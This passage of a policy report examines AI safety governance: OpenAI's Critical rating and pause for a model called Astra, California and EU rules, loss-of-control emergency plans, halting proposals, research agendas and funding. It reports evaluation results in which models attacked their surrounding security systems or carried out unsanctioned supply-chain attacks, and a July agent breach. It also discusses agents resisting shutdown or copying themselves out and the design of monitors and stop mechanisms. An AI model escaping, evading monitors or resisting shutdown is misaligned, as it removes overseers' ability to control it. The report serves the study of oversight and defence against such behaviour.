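AISI said the results supported the Critical rating OpenAI had given both models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the first of the two models, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as "hardened" or "many". OpenAI gave Astra the stricter rating, which is the right way to treat a borderline case.

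The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
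| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
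| 3 September | Opened Astra to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI slowed down and added new controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By Astra's release, OpenAI also required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, much as the Future of Life Institute had recommended in July.

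It is less clear that OpenAI did what the framework required. The breach, an accident, prompted the two-week pause. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, so OpenAI halted "further development" only on a generous reading. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the necessary safeguards. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, stronger protection for weights and monitoring of every agentic use of Astra. But the company published this list the day after concluding that Astra might be Critical, and it alone judged whether the list was enough.

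OpenAI also reached the Critical level before updating the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August. In late September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI was writing the rules for a Critical model when it already had one, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

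Evidence about the safeguards is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In simulations designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. But less than four weeks after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

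The tests measured different behaviour, so both results can be right. But OpenAI chose its own tests. Under its framework, a group of company leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and senior leadership decides. An outside body with the power to delay the release could have asked for the supply-chain test first.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is understandable, since one company's caution achieves less when the same ability is available elsewhere. But it makes each company's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor, which is a strong argument for putting some of these duties into law.

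### What the law requires developers to plan

Legislators have mostly built on the companies' own frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and note that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies accountable.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must define levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, describe the safeguards each level would need, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. That estimate is especially useful for planning because anyone can compare it with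 how long the safeguards will take to prepare.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and risks from models used only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury,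 they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one in July, with no reported injuries, could fall outside the first category, and people could dispute whether it belongs in the second. Legislators could fix this by requiring a report whenever a model gets into a system without permission.

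Both sets of rules let companies choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, but they can still make a company consider dangers it had left out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the two sets of rules. It includes risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, whereas the Preparedness Framework had excluded persuasion and listed autonomous replication only as a subject for more research.

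### Emergency plans for loss of control

A two-day deadline for reporting incidents does little to stop an agent that acts in minutes. Stopping such an agent requires an emergency plan that specifies in advance who will notice the problem, who can decide to intervene and what they can shut off.

The plan also has to fit the size of the emergency. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, drew 12 scenarios from them and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes harm too small or too brief to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. On this scale, the Hugging Face breach was a deviation. No emergency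 plan would help after a strict loss of control, so plans are mainly useful for stopping a smaller event from growing.

Inside a company, monitoring software will usually be the first to detect a problem. OpenAI's August system checks a model's internal activity as it writes each token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This is a sensible default because the teams don't have to prove that the danger is real before acting.

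OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output also stops, much as a train's air brakes come on when a hose breaks.

If both human stages took the full 30 minutes, stopping an agent would take just over an hour, and the shutdown itself would account for about 1% of that. Quicker detection would therefore save much more time than a faster off switch. An agent that can delete a company's records in five minutes would have finished long before the shutdown. Some of OpenAI's monitoring on Astra-class products stops suspicious activity automatically, which is faster but interrupts legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that this could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

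People also need to know who is in charge. For *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies about a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, a live drill in the past year, and a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. All of these use known methods. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause, since technical staff will see the danger first. This would help fill the gap in authority that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published policies.

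If the danger extends beyond the company, the warning has to reach the government. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials who receive a warning about AI would still need a list of possible responses and someone to explain the warning.

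Decisions made months earlier largely determine what people can shut off in an emergency. Apollo recommends limiting where people use an AI system, what tools it has and what it may do with them. If a power company never lets its AI agents change grid settings, it won't need to revoke that permission in an emergency.

The options are much worse once a hostile AI has spread across other people's computers. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three last resorts: destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the hostile one. He found serious problems with all three, which is another reason to invest in containment and the security of model weights.

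Governments have published little about how they would handle a loss of control. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on security incidents involving AI, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The playbook mainly covers attacks by people on AI systems. RAND has run exercises closer to loss of control, in which participants played senior American officials responding to cyberattacks by AI agents. Participants struggled to choose a response without knowing who or what was behind the attacks. If officials had the same difficulty in a real emergency, tracing the agents could matter as much as stopping them.

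No government appears to have published the results of a full exercise on loss of control. A first one need not be elaborate. Officials could assume that the agents in the July breach had reached a hospital network instead of an AI company, and time how long it takes to contact someone with the authority to act.

Apollo's longer-term worry is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough abilities, resources and permissions that a single fault could set off a disaster. While that state lasts, even a small yearly risk adds up. At an illustrative 2% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years would be about a third. Apollo therefore recommends avoiding or delaying this state where possible, and accepts that some systems should not be deployed at all.

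### Halting until the controls are ready

A company or government could also stop developing more capable AI until the missing controls exist. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how this might work if the American government brought all AGI development into one project. The project would halt at set levels of risk, and its staff would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block the training of a new model. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

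The report treats keeping AGI from autocratic states as a key priority, but argues that racing may not achieve this, because an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whichever country built it. The project should therefore keep the option of giving up the race. That would be difficult for an organisation founded to win it, so the report recommends a separate team to prepare for diplomacy and another to work on verification from the beginning.

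MIRI went much further in November 2025 with a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, along with research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Training GPT-4 in 2022 probably took about twenty times that much computing. People could keep using existing AI applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

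MIRI thought the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. A fixed limit on computing also becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve, and the treaty would be as hard to verify as any agreement on data centres.

Delay has a cost of its own, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considered only the interests of people alive now and assumed that a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and ageing. He compared it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence and could expect about 1,400 with it, building it increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance *p* that it kills everyone satisfies

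(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a planner more often has to choose between now and a year from now. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose, on Bostrom's assumptions, that superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, and that building it today carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year would then save lives overall if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 8% would easily justify the delay, but if nobody improved the controls during that year, waiting would lead to tens of millions more deaths.

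For many of the values Bostrom tried, the best plan was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, people could study the actual system, so nearsightedness would be less of a problem. But they would have to keep a very capable system contained while they studied it, and the breach in July gives some reason to doubt that they could. Bostrom also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by stopping only the most careful companies and letting the others catch up.

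Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, and the answer changes greatly if they count. Extinction would prevent every later life, so even a small reduction in its probability could justify decades of delay. The answer also depends on how much a superintelligence would extend life, which nobody knows. His argument is still a useful check on proposals to halt, because using it requires an estimate of how much safer each extra year would make people.

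What a halt achieves depends on what people do during it. When OpenAI paused training, its engineers had specific work to finish, such as isolating test environments and extending the monitoring, and the large run restarted once the new requirements were in place. The people planning a longer halt would need a similar list, with a test for when each item was done. They could write much of it today for security and monitoring. Nobody yet knows what the test would be for shutting down a system that resists, or for confirming that a model has the goals its developer intended.

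## What a research agenda on these controls would need to cover

A list of missing controls, with a test for when each one is finished, would be most of a research agenda. Published agendas for advanced AI mainly list topics, such as interpretability, and nobody can tell from a topic's name alone when the work is late or whether it has failed. These lists are still the best place to start, because together they name most of what a complete agenda would have to include.

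### Proposals from human-factors researchers

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered how human factors could contribute to the design of an AGI. They went through fifteen categories of human-factors method, using as their example Prometheus, an imaginary system from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that every category could contribute, that some methods would need extending, and that the effort should begin immediately. Because they ruled out none of the categories, a planner with a limited budget would still need to know which methods to leave out.

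In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Salmon and nine other researchers independently wrote short answers to the same three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human-factors ideas matter most, and how the field can help. Most took the danger seriously, and many wanted their field to work directly with AI developers, but they disagreed about much else.

Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines, did not accept that AGI was possible. She wanted narrow AI systems that each do one thing reliably, as one dog may be good at finding drugs and another at finding bombs. Cummings, a professor of robotics, was far more worried about people who think AGI has already arrived. She gave the example of Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car can drive itself in some conditions. Hancock expected professional design standards to arrive too late to influence AGI, and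 thought companies would drop human-centred design whenever it seemed to threaten their profits. McLean thought most of the field's methods were too static and often too slow, so researchers would need to combine them with computer simulations.

Developers have since built general-purpose models, so most planners are no longer deciding whether to take Cooke's alternative, but it is still a good argument for giving an agent only the tools its job requires. Cummings's worry applies to any reviewer who approves an agent's code because the explanation sounds right. Hancock was right about speed in at least one case, since OpenAI had a model at its Critical level before it had finished the rules for such a model. McLean's complaint is the most useful for an agenda because it points to a specific research task, turning hazard diagrams into simulations that analysts can rerun whenever a model changes.

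Some of the practical suggestions also belong in an agenda. Carden expected narrow AI to become general gradually, and wanted analysts to look for new risks each time a system gained a new function. Read recommended developing controls with the people who would have to implement them. Stanton suggested treating AI like any other risky change, with test scenarios, milestones, performance indicators and a way to reverse the change if the controls don't work as expected. He thought AGI was probably some way off, but his advice applies equally if it is close.

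### The Singapore Consensus

AI researchers have drawn up a much broader agenda, the Singapore Consensus, which first appeared in 2025. The organisers based the 2026 version on the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee and everyone attending a two-day meeting in Singapore in May, then revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government safety institutes and universities.

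The Consensus divides research into four areas:

- Risk assessment measures what a system can do, what it tends to do and how much harm could follow. It includes tests that still work when a model recognises them.
- Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result.
- Control has a narrower meaning here than in safety engineering. It covers monitoring a system after developers have built it and intervening when something goes wrong.
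- Societal resilience means preparing the rest of the world for failures and misuse, for example by patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Resilience did not have its own area in 2025. The contributors added it because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, which they took as evidence that prevention alone was not enough. The change brings the agenda closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's view and gives more room to surrounding controls.

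The contributors also warn that success in scalable oversight, the research on using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, would not necessarily make anyone safer, because a company could use the same methods to build AI more capable than people can reliably monitor. This isn't a reason to stop the research, but an agenda should ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway, and whether it would use the results to supervise its current models better or to justify building stronger ones.

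The Consensus leaves out policy research, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. They also acknowledge that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods. Someone who adopted the whole agenda would therefore still have to decide what comes first, who does it and which problems need better management rather than more research.

### How experts rank the measures

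Surveys can help decide which controls to research first. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The percentages below are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four.

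| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of a company's testing procedures | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Unlearning ranked near the bottom. Only 37% agreed that it would reduce disruption of critical sectors, although half thought it would help against weapons.

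Only six people in the sample (7.9%) worked in industry. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Those assumptions probably favour audits and reporting, which can easily become paperwork when nobody enforces them.

A newer survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), covers research rather than company practice. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 technical areas, 53 took part. They gave each area they knew two ratings from 1 to 5: how much solving its main problems would reduce severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

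Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first among the research areas, with a score of 21.25. Testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction and testing whether they deceive came next, and monitoring AI agents was fourth, with 19.70. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm.

The exact order of the areas means little because so few people rated each one. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. Agent monitoring's high rank is more reliable because it had nine ratings on each question. The general preference for evaluation is more reliable still, because it appears across many areas and Uuk's respondents shared it.

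The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks risks rather than the measures for reducing them. In this Delphi study, run in late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. They considered 24 risks over five years, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual and then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

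With those efforts, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. The experts may also have imagined quite different efforts, so the survey is better evidence of what worries them than of how well any control works.

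### Where the rankings and the agendas disagree

The measures that Uuk's experts liked best mostly use methods companies already know, such as incident reporting and outside audits. The Singapore Consensus concentrates on problems that need new science. A research agenda would need to draw on both, because a planner who read only the Consensus could miss whistleblower protection, or might conclude from the survey alone that little research was necessary.

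Research that takes a long time also ranks low in surveys that ask about quick results. O'Brien's respondents gave access control an average of 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for progress within two years on $10 million. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. Multiplying the two scores lowers the ranking of these areas because they need a lot of time and money. But a long lead time is usually a reason to start early. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, and any agenda that uses their ranking should do the same.

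Unlearning is a priority in the Consensus, particularly for models with public weights, yet it ranked near the bottom of the 2024 survey. Both judgements can be right, because the survey asked what would happen if developers used the measure, and current unlearning methods are easy to reverse. A low score could be a reason to improve a method or to abandon it, so an agenda has to state in advance what would count as failure.

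A complete agenda would need work on competition law, taxation and checks on government, because better tests for deception and stronger sandboxes would do little about inequality or the centralisation of power. Saeri's experts thought that, after pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, these two would be about as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Different people would probably need to do this work.

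### What each entry has to state

An agenda that people can act on needs at least six pieces of information about every control.

Each entry in the agenda should state the hazard that the control addresses. Hazard analysis should already have identified the hazard, and writing it down lets people notice when it has changed. The entry should also state what evidence would show that the control works, preferably the result of a test that the control could fail. Since the future system can't be tested yet, the entry needs to name a stand-in, usually an existing model, and describe the most important differences between the two.

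A research agenda would need to name an owner for each control. Saeri and colleagues found that experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. The people most exposed to a failure therefore usually can't fix it. Naming "developers" is too vague. The owner should be a person or an organisation with a budget and the authority to use it, and someone else should test the control.

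Each control's due date should be tied to one of the four moments when a control can be needed (training, internal use, release or widespread use), with a calendar date as a backstop. Subtracting the lead time from the due date gives the date to start work on the control.

The last item is a condition for dropping the control, which published agendas tend to leave out. People can agree on one much more easily at the beginning than after they have built careers on a method. Setting one early might have led some researchers working on penalties for side effects to change direction sooner.

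Here is how one entry might look. The numbers and dates are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | A way to stop an AI agent, and every process it has started in its developer's data centre, without its cooperation |
| Hazard | The agent disables the stop command, or leaves other processes running after it stops |
| Evidence | 300 drills in a row in which everything stops within 60 seconds |
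| Substitute | A current agent that researchers have trained to resist and told how the mechanism works |
| Owner | The developer's head of infrastructure builds it; an outside evaluator runs the drills and can delay internal use of a new model |
| Due | Before internal use of any model that resists a stop command in testing, and by 31 December 2027 at the latest |
| Drop it if | Agents still get round it after two redesigns, or the developer starts running agents across sites that nobody can stop together |

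If building the mechanism takes nine months and the drills take three, work has to start by the beginning of January 2027. The number of drills is 300 because a mechanism that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding in all of them. Passing every drill would therefore be fairly good evidence that the mechanism fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

That holds only for agents like the substitute. A more capable agent might find a weakness that this one missed, so the evaluator should repeat the drills with each new model. One failure in a hundred would also be far too many if no other safeguard could prevent a disaster. The entry doesn't cover an agent that has already copied itself to another company's computers. That case needs its own entry, with a different owner.

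Dropping a control does not remove the hazard it was meant to address. If the stop mechanism still failed after two redesigns, the developer would have to restrict what its agents could do, or not run the model at all, until another control addressed the same hazard. The agenda should state this requirement explicitly, because otherwise a company could treat a control's failure as permission to go without it.

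Some entries will have gaps. For a control that confirms a model's goals, for example, researchers first need to work out what would count as evidence. The agenda should leave such gaps visible rather than fill them with scores from whatever tests are available.

Entries also depend on one another. Stopping a system quickly achieves little if the problem is detected late, so the monitoring entry needs a due date at least as early as the shutdown entry's. A planner who lists these dependencies can see which delays would hold up everything else.

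### Money and staff

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the charitable funding platform Manifund and updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026.

Both totals are rough, because many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, so some of that money may go to dangers other than AI. The totals also leave out government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

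Pledges can take a long time to become grants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million this year. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

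Even the higher total is small compared with the money going into AI itself. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. The philanthropic total for 2026 is about 1.5% of that yearly average. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems were much smaller, at up to £4 million.

The workforce has grown more slowly than funding. A rough count for 2025 found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total grew 2.75-fold in three years, while funding may more than triple in one. Unless many more people joined in 2026, experienced staff are probably now harder to find than money, at least for technical work.

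*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) also identifies access to technical talent as the bottleneck. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has supported several hundred people since 2021. The paper examines whether IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, could supply more. Human-factors researchers are another possible source, since they already know how to analyse dangerous systems, but they would need to learn how AI models work. Cummings proposed roughly this kind of joint training.

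The 13 funders also have few people to choose projects. Together they have about 140 staff working on AI safety, and one expects to give away $40 million this year with about one full-time employee. Several of the largest find most of their projects through their own research and take few or no applications. An agenda that stated the evidence, owner and due date for each control would be much easier for them to judge than a general proposal to work on oversight.

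### What companies will pay for

Companies will pay for most of the work that makes their products easier to sell. Customers hesitate to buy agents that delete files or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so developers have good reason to make agents more reliable and defend them against such attacks. They also have reason to filter out casual misuse, which brings bad publicity and lawsuits. Automated safety experiments and much of scalable oversight should attract funding too, because the same methods help build more capable models.

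Companies already have a reason to pay for some security, because they want to keep criminals away from their model weights. But much of the benefit of stopping a hostile state goes to people outside the company, which is a good reason for governments to share the cost of secure buildings and new chips.

Companies have much less reason to look for evidence that could delay their own products. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may benefit from understating what a model can do, so it may invest too little in finding hidden abilities, although some companies do work on this. More broadly, Saeri and colleagues explain that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while the benefits go to society at large. Independent audits, verification between countries, emergency exercises and the protection of hospitals all have this problem to some degree. Public and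 philanthropic money should go to these areas first.

It is less clear whether developers will fund research on shutting down a system that resists. Every developer wants to be able to stop its own agents, but a method for AI far more capable than today's would bring in little revenue until such a system existed. One small fund specialises in corrigibility, and in its first round it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. That is a very small sum for a control that nobody knows how to build, although other funders support related work.

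Companies sometimes lose so little by sharing that they need only a little encouragement to do it. No developer gains from having instructions for biological weapons in its training data, so rivals could use the same filter without giving up an advantage. The Singapore Consensus describes several such areas of mutual interest, including incident reporting, for which it cites the example of aircraft manufacturers that pool their accident data.

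Letting a rival inspect its security is a much bigger step for a company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for weaknesses such as sandboxes a model could escape. The prize could cover much of the cost of a first inspection but is probably too small to persuade a company that fears what the inspectors would find.
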